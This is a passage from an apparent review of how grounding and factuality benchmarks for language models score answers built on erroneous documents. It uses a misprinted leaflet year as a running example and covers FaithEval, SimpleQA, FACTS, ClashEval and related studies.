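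Bi and colleagues report $P_c$, the share of responses that give the planted answer, and $P_o$, the share that give the true answer. They combine the two in the memorization ratio that Longpre and colleagues used, with $P_c$ as the share of substitute answers.

A response can mention the planted answer to reject it, so $P_c$ excludes any response that negates the planted answer or also contains the true one.

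This rule would exclude the flagged answer about the leaflet from $P_c$ because it gives both years. The answer would count towards $P_o$ because it contains 1889, so it would raise the memorization ratio just as a silent correction does. A reply that reports 1899 and calls it wrong, without offering another year, would count towards neither. FaithEval's looser matching could credit a flagged answer by accident, but Bi and colleagues deliberately designed their rule to prevent this.

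| Model | Planted answer, QA | Planted answer, MR | Planted answer, MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 45.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4 | 32.6% | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4% | 17.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o gave the true answer in only 30.3% of its responses on the MC set, but its memorization ratio was 94.8% because the ratio excludes the 68.1% of responses that count towards neither share. Some of these may be plain mistakes, and some may flag a problem without offering an alternative. Others may accept one false fact and reject the next, for instance by agreeing that Moore was American and then naming the real president. The metrics don't separate these cases, so it is impossible to tell how often GPT-4o pointed out a problem.

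A model's score also depends partly on how the prompt is worded. When Bi and colleagues combined an opinion-based prompt with an explicit instruction, both taken from earlier work, Qwen2 7B's share of planted answers on the QA set rose from 24.0% to 58.0%, while Llama 3 8B's fell slightly, from 35.8% to 32.7%.

Bi and colleagues observe that larger and newer models tend to follow planted errors less, and suggest that these models have become more confident in what they know. They add that the trend needs more experiments. FaithEval's ranking is consistent with this trend, as is the finding by Longpre and colleagues that the memorization ratio rose as their models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

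A simpler explanation for part of the trend may be that stronger models have learned more of the true answers. Mistral 7B had learned fewer of FaithEval's science facts than any other model tested, so fewer of the false passages contradicted what it had learned. FaithEval's counterfactual score covers all the questions, whether or not the model had learned the true answer, so it reflects both a tendency to follow the text and ignorance of the facts.

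Bi and colleagues saw the low scores as a defect to correct, and went on to train models to prefer the planted answers.

### How a safety test suite adopted the rule

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) describe a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that runs more than 40 safety and security tests, including FaithEval in its hallucination category. They have used it on over 50 models and intend it partly for people choosing a model.

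Deniz and colleagues state FaithEval's rule more bluntly than Ming and colleagues do. They say the response must stick to the context "even when that context is flawed or contradicts common sense", and that on counterfactual items the model should ignore real-world knowledge. They also warn that erroneous information can have severe consequences in high-stakes fields, yet a model passes the counterfactual items by giving the erroneous answer.

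The same category includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common misconceptions, and SimpleQA, where a model passes by giving the right fact or admitting that it doesn't know. These tests supply no document, so a model could in principle satisfy both them and FaithEval by answering differently when a document is supplied. The platform averages the tests in each category into one score, so a model can improve its hallucination score by rejecting a popular myth in one test and by agreeing that wood is magnetic in another.

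Counterfactual items have a small effect on the overall hallucination score. They make up about a fifth of FaithEval, which is one of five tests in the category. If the tests count equally, these items determine about 4% of the score. A model that improved from GPT-4o's 47.5% on them to 100% would gain roughly two points. Someone comparing models by the overall score alone couldn't tell whether the gain came from inventing fewer facts or repeating more errors.

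## How factuality benchmarks score the same answer

Factuality benchmarks compare an answer with a verified fact, and most supply no document. SimpleQA, one of the tests in aiXamine's hallucination category, consists of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI had one trainer write each question with its answer and a second trainer answer the question independently (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A question stayed only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

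The answer key therefore also depends on documents and inherits some of their problems. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, in some cases because reputable websites disagree, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. But a misprint in one leaflet would probably not get into the key, whereas a grounding test scores answers against the leaflet itself.

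### Three grades

A judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and assigns one of three grades. Its prompt illustrates the grades with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

| Grade | When it applies | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "sasha and malia obama" |
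| Incorrect | The answer contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan." |
| Not attempted | The answer lacks part or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know." |

Wei and colleagues did no formal study of the judge, but they read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two of the grades.

Cheng and colleagues adapt this scheme for FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite in which models answer from memory. It has 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Three people checked each reference answer against the web and marked it inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it or the topic was disputed. Questions with inaccurate answers were kept only if they could be corrected, so the test contains few facts on which good sources disagree. Cheng and colleagues also added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where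 the judge can't tell whether a model's answer matches the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each model answer three times, and the score is the average.

Leaving "unknown" aside, let $c$, $i$ and $n$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers. Accuracy $A$, attempted accuracy $T$ and their harmonic mean $F_1$ are

$$A = \frac{c}{c+i+n}, \qquad T = \frac{c}{c+i}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2AT}{A+T} = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

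In the December 2025 results, o3 had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%). But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 did better on attempted accuracy (64.3% to 58.2%) and on $F_1$ (59.7 to 57.6).

Accuracy never rewards a model for declining, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. $F_1$ rewards it a little. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing still raises the expected $F_1$ whenever the model is more than 50% sure, but their formula implies a lower threshold of half the model's current $F_1$. For GPT-5, that threshold is about 30%. They suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and $-p$ for a wrong answer. With $p = 9$, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

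Neither SimpleQA nor FACTS Parametric gives the model a source document, so neither has measured how models respond to an erroneous one. The grading rule implies that a model that repeated a source's date of "1899" without noting the error would be marked wrong, because the reference answer is 1889.

### Grading two flagged answers

A judge model can also use the published SimpleQA prompt to grade answers that flag the error. For the leaflet question, the judge receives the reference answer, 1889, but not the leaflet.

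The flagged answer used so far is "The leaflet gives 1899, but that conflicts with what I know: construction finished in 1889." It commits to the reference answer, 1889, and rejects 1899 as the leaflet's claim, so the grade should be "correct". One of the prompt's examples supports this reading. It gives the daughters' names as Malia Ann and Natasha Marian, then explains that people call them Malia and Sasha, and it counts as correct despite the extra names. But the prompt has no example of an answer that mentions a false statement in order to reject it, and a judge could fail the flagged answer just because it contains "1899".

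A less certain model might write, "The leaflet gives 1899, but I remember 1889, and I can't tell which is right." This is probably "incorrect". The prompt counts an answer as incorrect if it offers Malia and Sasha as one possibility and other pairs of names as alternatives. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the question is which Dutch player scored in a football match, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect. "Not attempted" doesn't fit the leaflet answer, because it includes 1889. The prompt makes no exception for an answer that asserts neither year, though such an answer arguably contradicts nothing.

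The uncertain answer therefore gets the same grade as one that repeats 1899 without comment. It lowers $F_1$ more than "I don't know" would, because an incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator and an unattempted one adds 1. Yet a visitor would learn more from the two years than from "I don't know", and could look up which is right. The rule makes sense for SimpleQA, where a model could otherwise list several guesses and get the point. When the model has been given a document, however, the second year may be a report of what the document contains, and the judge cannot tell such a report from a guess.

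Adding general caution to a wrong answer does not earn credit either. One of the prompt's examples of an incorrect answer tentatively gives a wrong name and recommends checking for updated information. An answer that probably earns at least two-thirds of a point in the first version of FACTS Grounding would score zero here.

Other researchers have shortened or loosened the prompt, which changes some of these grades. The version in *Cortex* (2026) is at least as strict as the original, failing any answer that is contradictory or adds a false claim. But its judge receives only an answer extracted from the model's reply, so if the extraction step returns "1889", the judge never sees the warning about the leaflet and it can't affect the grade. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and the judge must ignore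 explanations and linguistic cues. The uncertain answer covers 1889, so it might pass. Two benchmarks with the same three grades can therefore grade it differently.

### Longer answers

A biography or an explanation can be partly right, so researchers split it into separate claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), tested on biographies, uses a language model to break the text into atomic facts, much as Lee and colleagues later did to measure grounding. The evaluator checks each fact against Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023.

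*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks facts against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and discards any that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs several searches for each remaining fact and checks whether the results support it. If $S$ facts are supported and $N$ are not, precision is $S/(S+N)$. A short answer could get perfect precision with one supported fact, so the method also computes recall as $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the number of supported facts a reader would want, and combines the two in an $F_1$ score. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts.

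Like FACTS Grounding, both methods check text against a source, but the evaluator, not the model's user, chooses the source. If Wikipedia had the wrong year, FActScore would reward the wrong year too.

The flagged answer contains two facts. Wikipedia supports the year 1889 but doesn't cover the leaflet's contents, so the FActScore would be ½. An answer that silently corrected the error would score 1, and one that silently followed it would score 0. SAFE might discard the claim about the leaflet as irrelevant, which would raise the flagged answer's precision to 1, or keep the claim and find no support for it. These scores are again inferred from the rules, since neither evaluation supplies an erroneous document. They suggest that a factuality score can penalise a model for accurately reporting what the user's document contains, because the evaluator doesn't have the document.

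### ClashEval

Some benchmarks supply a false document but count only the true answer as correct. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They first recorded a model's answer to each question without a document. They then supplied a passage with the answer changed and checked whether the model switched.

The size of the change varied. Doses, records and news figures became anything from a tenth of the original to ten times as large. Names changed slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Wu and colleagues also included the unaltered passages, because a model could otherwise do perfectly by ignoring every document. They define accuracy as

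$$\Pr\big[\,r(q \mid c)\ \text{is right} \;\big|\; c\ \text{is right or}\ r(q)\ \text{is right}\,\big]$$

where $r(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ without a document and $r(q \mid c)$ is its answer with passage $c$. The condition leaves out questions where both the passage and the model's own answer are wrong, since the model then has no right answer to choose.

| Model | Own answer right, passage wrong: took the passage's answer | Own answer right, passage wrong: kept its own | Own answer wrong, passage right: took the passage's answer |
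|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one 60.8% of the time, which they treat as a serious weakness. FaithEval reports that the same model gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time and treats that rate as too low. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the two groups of researchers wanted opposite changes in the model's behaviour.

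Claude Opus took the false answer about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted correct passages just as readily, so a model can resist false documents without becoming less willing to learn from documents in general. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so it is not a guide to current systems.

Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It stayed with 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the passage gave 45 mg. Models are therefore more likely to adopt a subtle error, such as the one in a leaflet that is ten years out.

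Models were also less likely to follow a passage when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the passage, each relative to its usual level in that condition, and keeps the more confident answer. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer when the passage was right, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

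Adding four related documents to the altered one had a similar effect. GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time with five documents, compared with 58.2% with one in the same experiment. It also accepted correct passages slightly less often, at 86.8% compared with 90.3%.

The prompt also affects how closely a model follows the passage. The standard ClashEval prompt instructs the model to use the retrieved context to answer the question. Wu and colleagues also tried a strict version that forbids relying on previous knowledge and a loose one that invites the model to use its judgment, and GPT-4 followed the passages less with the loose version. A model that obeyed the strict prompt perfectly would do exactly what FACTS Grounding requires, but it would get every altered question wrong under ClashEval's answer key.

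Wu and colleagues sort the responses by whether they use the model's own earlier answer, the passage's answer, or neither. They have no category for a response that gives both answers and explains the conflict.

An earlier benchmark, *RECALL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), also supplied false context and rewarded models for not being misled. It included a text-generation task as well as questions, and in that task a planted error can reappear in the middle of a longer passage. The false context easily misled the models of the time, and simple remedies helped only a little.

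### Newer models and false passages

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context compliance" for cases where a retrieved passage determines a model's answer even though the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. The paper's benchmark, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions from three existing datasets. Each question comes with an original passage and an altered one, which swaps a name, shifts a date, introduces a logical contradiction or adds distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the alterations and was also the main model tested in the experiments, which ran between January and March 2026.

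The standard prompt ends with "Based on the context, answer concisely", but the key contains the true answer. A model that takes the instruction literally can therefore lose points for doing so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the standard prompt with two others. A conflict-aware prompt tells the model to prefer well-established facts when the passage contradicts them. Their own method, Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), has five steps. The model:

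1. extracts the passage's answer;
2. gives its own answer;
3. compares the two;
4. identifies the premise that causes any conflict and checks it against established knowledge;
5. settles on a final answer.

With altered passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0% with the standard prompt, 73.5% with the conflict-aware prompt and 78.1% with CDD, so the conflict-aware prompt alone accounted for most of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini with the standard prompt, at 79.0%, 76.0% and 79.4%, and gained only two to five points from CDD. They may have scored higher partly because a rival model wrote the alterations.

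Without any passage, Gemini scored only 44.7%, so the altered passages helped it overall, and the 63.0% doesn't measure how often it resisted a false one. Chen and colleagues think many of the altered passages still contained evidence for the true answer, so a model could sometimes get it right by reading closely. ClashEval, by contrast, recorded whether the model knew the answer beforehand.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues took 500 questions from TruthfulQA and supplied a common misconception as the only context. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15.0% with the standard prompt and 62.0% with CDD. The test is a deliberate worst case, and Chen and colleagues didn't run the same questions without a passage, so it isn't clear how many correct answers the misconceptions displaced. But the 47-point gain suggests that Gemini followed the passage on many questions it could have answered correctly.

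CDD had a cost. With unaltered passages, Gemini's accuracy fell from 84.9% with the standard prompt to 67.2%. If $x$ is the share of passages that are wrong, the two methods break even when

$$84.9(1-x) + 63.0x = 67.2(1-x) + 78.1x$$

which gives $x \approx 0.54$. On these figures, CDD improves overall accuracy only if more than half the passages contain errors, and most real collections are surely better than that.

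CDD also makes the model write out the conflict, so its reasoning often contains something close to a flagged answer. But the prompt asks for a concise final answer in a separate field, and the scoring compares that answer with the key. A user who sees only the final field gets a silent correction. Chen and colleagues mention special rules for hedged answers, but their appendix does not include them.

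To test whether the written reasoning affected the answer, the researchers inserted a statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy with CDD fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy changed little. The inserted text was partly an instruction, so the drop doesn't prove that Gemini had been relying on its own reasoning. The Claude results raise the possibility that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation of the conflict without one causing the other.

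### Medical trials of a ladder

A truth key requires a true answer, but questions based on some false documents don't have one. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about medical treatments, each with reports of randomised trials and an expert conclusion from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They then replaced the treatment in both the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items.

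One altered report was about the effect of "ladder" on people with HIV. Llama 3.1 8B concluded that offering ladder to those who tested positive significantly increased the number who started treatment. This accurately summarizes the altered report, but nobody has run such a trial, so an answer key would have no verified effect to include.

Mo and colleagues therefore measure how often a model chooses "uncertain" instead of "higher", "lower" or "no difference", and how often its answer matches the original Cochrane conclusion. They don't grade the answers as true or false. They call the rate of matches evidence adherence and stress that a higher rate isn't necessarily better. It is in effect a grounding score, because a model can match the original conclusion only by treating the replacement as a real treatment.

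The nine models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Without the trial reports, models chose "uncertain" more often for the replaced treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments. Prompting them to question the plausibility of the evidence helped somewhat, but the average increase in "uncertain" answers was still below 13 percentage points for every model. Larger models weren't noticeably more cautious.

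Mo and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether each model's reasoning recognised that the replacement made no sense as a treatment. With toxic substances and trial reports, up to 80% of responses showed no sign of recognising this. Others reinterpreted the term to make it fit, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Explicit objections were rare, though one model wrote that cocaine would not form part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability.

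Some of the confident answers may have been correct, because many of the questions ask what follows from "these studies", and "higher" can be the right answer to that. The answer options also don't separate the judgment that the reports are fabricated from the judgment that the evidence is too thin, since "uncertain" is the only choice for both. When models answered freely, Claude converted their replies into the same four options, so a reply that reported the trial result and warned that it was implausible got a single label. Mo and colleagues don't prescribe one correct response to all such evidence, but they argue that current models put too much weight on faithfulness.

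### Both rules in the FACTS suite

FACTS Search scores answers that draw on documents by whether they are true. Many of its 1,884 questions take several steps to answer. For one, the model must identify who had the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 and then find how many solo studio albums that person had released before reaching that position. The model can search the web through Brave any number of times, and the results go into its context. Gemini 2.0 Flash then grades the answer against a reference as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three people had confirmed through Google Search that each reference answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 83.8%, followed by GPT-5 with 77.7%.

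The judge compares the answer with the reference, not with the search results. If Brave returned a page with the leaflet's text and a model answered "1899", the answer would fail because it contradicts the reference. If the same page were the document in FACTS Grounding, "1899" would pass and "1889" would fail. Both results count towards the same FACTS Score, although FACTS Grounding tells models to use only the document, while FACTS Search gives them a search tool to find the correct answer.

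*SealQA* (2025) likewise uses the SimpleQA grading template for models that search the web, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In such tests, a model that finds a page with false information has good reason to look for another source, whereas FACTS Grounding provides only one document.

FACTS Search doesn't measure how well models resist errors in the pages they retrieve, however. Cheng and colleagues planted no errors and don't report how often the search results contained any. They also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so for that model at least, an error in a page would rarely conflict with an answer it already knew. A wrong answer could come from an error in a page, a poor search or a mistake in combining several facts, and the published scores don't separate these causes.

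The suite's image test, FACTS Multimodal, comes closest to applying both rules to one answer. Its judge fails a response that contradicts the reference facts, common knowledge or the image. If the image were a photograph of the misprinted leaflet, "construction finished in 1899" would contradict the historical record, and "the leaflet gives 1889" would contradict the image. An answer that reported the leaflet's year as 1899 and then corrected it to 1889 would contradict neither, although Cheng and colleagues don't describe testing such a case.

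## The same answers under both rules, and whether the conflict is real

The table below scores the five leaflet answers under both rules. The grounding score is 1 if the leaflet supports every sentence that needs support, as FACTS Grounding requires, and 0 otherwise. The factuality score is 1 if a judge would grade the answer "correct" against the reference year, 1889, as in SimpleQA, and 0 otherwise. The scores are based on a plain reading of the published prompts, and a question mark shows where another reading is reasonable.

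| Kind of answer | What the visitor learns | Grounding | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent following | 1899 | 1 | 0 |
| Attributed following | 1899, according to the leaflet | 1 | 0 |
| General caution | 1899, but check it | 1? | 0 |
| Silent correction | 1889 | 0 | 1 |
| Flagged answer | The leaflet gives 1899, but the year was 1889 | 0? | 1? |

The two uncertain grounding scores depend on whether the judges that Jacovi and colleagues used would exempt the advice as a disclaimer and the flag as an opinion. The flagged answer's factuality score is also uncertain. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reproduces SimpleQA-style grading instructions, which allow hedging only if the answer contains the full reference answer and "no incorrect information or contradictions", so a strict judge could count "1899" as incorrect information even though the answer rejects it.

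The factuality scores of 0 are more certain. A wrong answer with a general caution still scores 0, because hedging doesn't excuse the error. An answer that attributes the wrong claim to the source is literally true, and a judge might grade it "not attempted" instead of "incorrect", but both grades score 0.

Even the grounding score of 1 for silent following depends on the judge grading against the source alone, and judges don't always do this. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare answers with a reference answer. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home. The passage recommended motor oil, and the reference answer was "Yes". When a model repeated the passage's advice, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for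 chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. This was a different grading task from FACTS Grounding, so it shows only that such lapses happen.

### What an average of the two scores rewards

The obvious way to combine the two rules is to average them. Let $G$ be the grounding score, $F$ the factuality score and $w$ the weight on grounding, between 0 and 1. The combined score is

$$S = wG + (1-w)F$$

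With equal weights, all five answers get 0.5. An answer that gives a visitor the wrong year with no warning therefore scores the same as one that gives the right year with an explanation.

Changing the weight $w$ doesn't help much. The three answers that give 1899 as the completion date score $w$, while silent correction and the flagged answer both score $1-w$. The best policy is to repeat the leaflet if $w$ is above ½ and to correct it if $w$ is below ½. The flagged answer never scores higher than silent correction, so a model gains nothing by disclosing that the leaflet is wrong.

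Judge errors could break the tie. Suppose a grounding judge is more likely to pass the flagged answer than the silent correction, by a probability $p$, and a factuality judge fails the flagged answer with probability $r$ but always passes the correction. The flag then comes out ahead if

$$wp > (1-w)r$$

With equal weights, this means $p$ must be larger than $r$. Neither Jacovi and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report anything that could be used to estimate these two numbers. A model could still learn to flag or not to flag because of them, but that would be an accidental result of how the judges err.

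The tie also depends on scoring each answer as all or nothing. The flagged answer earned ⅔ under Lee and colleagues' method of counting grounded facts and ½ under FActScore. Averaging those with weight $w$ on grounding gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{w}{6}$, or about 0.58 with equal weights, compared with 0.5 for either silent answer. The flagged answer scores highest when $w$ is between about 0.43 and 0.6. But the extra credit comes from including one fact that the leaflet supports and one that is true. "The leaflet gives 1899. Construction finished in 1889." would score equally well without mentioning the disagreement.

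### The FACTS Score as an average

The FACTS Score is a real example of such an average. Google DeepMind (2025) defines it as the average accuracy over the suite's four benchmarks, so each counts for a quarter. The benchmarks ask different questions, so no single answer about the leaflet receives 0.5. The average instead reflects how a model tends to answer across those questions.

Suppose the same share $e$ of questions in FACTS Grounding and FACTS Search depends on an erroneous source, and the models tested know the true answers. A model that always repeats the source gains $e$ on Grounding only, while one that always corrects it gains $e$ on Search only. Either habit adds $e/4$ to the FACTS Score, as does always flagging the error. Nobody has published a value for $e$, which may well be too small to matter.

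Several models rank very differently on Grounding and on Parametric, the test of answering from memory. The ranks below are out of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues evaluated on all four tests.

| Model | Grounding (rank) | Parametric (rank) | Declined to answer on Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4) | 76.4% (1) | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2) | 30.7% (9) | 5.1% |
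| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% (7) | 16.0% (14) | 67.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% (10) | 58.6% (3) | 7.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% (14) | 57.1% (4) | 1.9% |

Because the FACTS Score is an average, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score almost the same (52.0 and 50.4), although Flash is almost twice as accurate on Grounding and o3 is almost twice as accurate on Parametric.

The table doesn't show a trade-off between models built to follow documents and models built to rely on what they know. Parametric supplies no document, so a low score there can't come from following one. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% mostly because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, and it was right on about half of those it attempted. On Grounding, o3 could have lost its points by adding claims, true or false, that the documents didn't support, even if the documents were accurate.

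A trade-off should also make models that rank high on one test rank low on the other. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between Grounding and Parametric is about 0.28, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). This correlation is weakly positive, but with so few models it is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on Grounding and second on Parametric.

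Gemini 2.5 Flash looks like a better candidate, since it ranks second on Grounding and last on Search. But it is one of the two Grounding judges, so it may have favoured its own answers, and the Search set leaves out every question the model could answer without searching.

### The objection that these are different tasks

A defender of the benchmarks can say that there is nothing to reconcile. FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can report what a document contains, SimpleQA tests what it knows, and a good model should be able to do both. The argument has three premises:

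1. Each test makes clear where the answer should come from.
2. A model can use whichever source the test calls for.
3. A model that does so can get full marks on both tests.

FACTS Grounding and SimpleQA both make clear which source the answer should come from. Epi-Scale does not, because its standard prompt points to the passage but its answer key contains the true answer.

A model can also get full marks on both tests, as the table of leaflet answers shows. It scores 1 each time if it answers "1899" when restricted to the leaflet and "1889" when asked from memory. The two benchmarks are therefore compatible in the sense that one model could satisfy both, but whether models can switch between the two answers is an empirical question.

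### How well models switch between sources

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, tested this directly. They took false passages from Monea and colleagues' collection and asked each question twice, once with an instruction to use only the passage and once with an instruction to ignore it. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the model gives the passage's answer to question $i$ when told to use the passage, and let $k_i$ be 1 if it gives the answer from its own knowledge when told to ignore the passage. Over $N$ questions,

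$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i k_i$$

A model that repeats the passage, regardless of the instruction, is right half the time but has a pair accuracy of 0. Pair accuracy is therefore a good measure of what the defender's argument depends on.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored about 90% after further training on 2,048 examples, and about 88% when given ten worked examples in the prompt instead. With further training, models from three families scored 85% to 95%. The skill transferred imperfectly, as Llama's score fell somewhat on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and a lot on arithmetic in which the passage redefined a number, for instance by stating that 5 equals 9.

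Minder and colleagues also found a direction in Llama's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, that seems to control which source it uses. Shifting the activations along that direction, with no written instruction, gave a pair accuracy of 73% in the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the task. The same version scored well below that with written instructions, so it apparently already had an ability to switch sources that the instructions only partly brought out.

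Sun and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks and a stronger model, GPT-5.2. They first asked each model, in several wordings, to confirm or reject possible answers to a question. They kept the questions on which the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others, then paired each with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model accepted that a boulder had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

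The same material then appeared in five tasks:

- copying the relevant sentence from the passage;
- answering only from the passage;
- answering only from the model's own knowledge;
- combining the passage with the model's own knowledge;
- answering from two passages that disagree.

Contradictions barely affected copying. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its own knowledge. When it had to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a matching passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible but contradictory one, even though the prompt explicitly told it to "ignore everything given to you". A leaflet that is ten years out of date is much more like a plausible contradiction than an absurd one.

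These figures measure whether models followed the instructions, not whether their answers were true. In the own-knowledge task, the answer scored as right is the model's prior belief, even though many of the plausible contradictions come from real sources and may be correct. For example, one question was about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. The model's prior belief was fishing, but the passage listed work in IT, medicine and trading. The prompt also allowed more than one choice, so GPT-5.2 may have lost some points by selecting both answers.

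Firmer instructions gave mixed results when Sun and colleagues tried three strengths of wording on two small models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". With plausible contradictions, Mistral 7B's accuracy in the own-knowledge task was 18.5% with the weak wording, 15.3% with the neutral one and 23.1% with the strong one. OLMo2 7B's average over all tasks fell from 44.5 with the neutral wording to 30.8 with the strong one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the wording changes the level of the scores but not the pattern. The check is less reassuring than they suggest, because their conclusion holds for Mistral's own-knowledge results but not for its passage-only results. There, Mistral did better with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones at all three strengths, the reverse of the main experiment.

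The most telling results for a possible trade-off come from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues added an explanation to the plausible passages, giving reasons why the contradicting answer was right. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B:

| Passage | Told to use only the passage | Told to use only its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 70.2% | 25.7% |
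| Contradicts it plausibly, with an explanation | 85.5% | 4.1% |
| Contradicts it absurdly | 41.6% | 48.4% |

The explanation raised accuracy by 15 points on one task and lowered it by 22 on the other. It would not have affected a model that switched perfectly between following the passage and disregarding it, as each task required. Qwen seems instead to have followed the passage more when it was more convincing, whether or not the task called for that.

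The defender can fairly reply that this is a weakness in the models, not the benchmarks. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that training can remove much of it, at least for simple questions. For a model that switches well, the opposite scores for "1899" and "1889" are no more contradictory than opposite answers to two different questions.

### When the request doesn't name a source

The argument depends on someone telling the model which source to use. If the visitor hands over the leaflet and asks, "What year does the leaflet give?", the answer 1899 is both grounded and true, and it would match an answer key written for that question. If the visitor asks, "When was construction finished?", the question is about the tower, and the leaflet is only one piece of evidence.

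Minder and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for the main argument of a newspaper opinion article and then for criticisms of the article. The article is the right source for the first answer but a poor one for the second, because it may present misleading claims as established fact. The user gives no instruction about sources, but a sensible reader would still know not to rely on the article for the second answer.

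The visitor's question about the tower is harder to interpret. The visitor could be asking for the true date or for the date in the leaflet, and someone who trusts the leaflet has no reason to say which. Neither benchmark has a rule for this case, since every document in FACTS Grounding comes with an instruction to use it and SimpleQA has no documents. Neither benchmark shows how often real users fail to say which source the answer should come from, though plausibly most people who paste in a document never think to do so.

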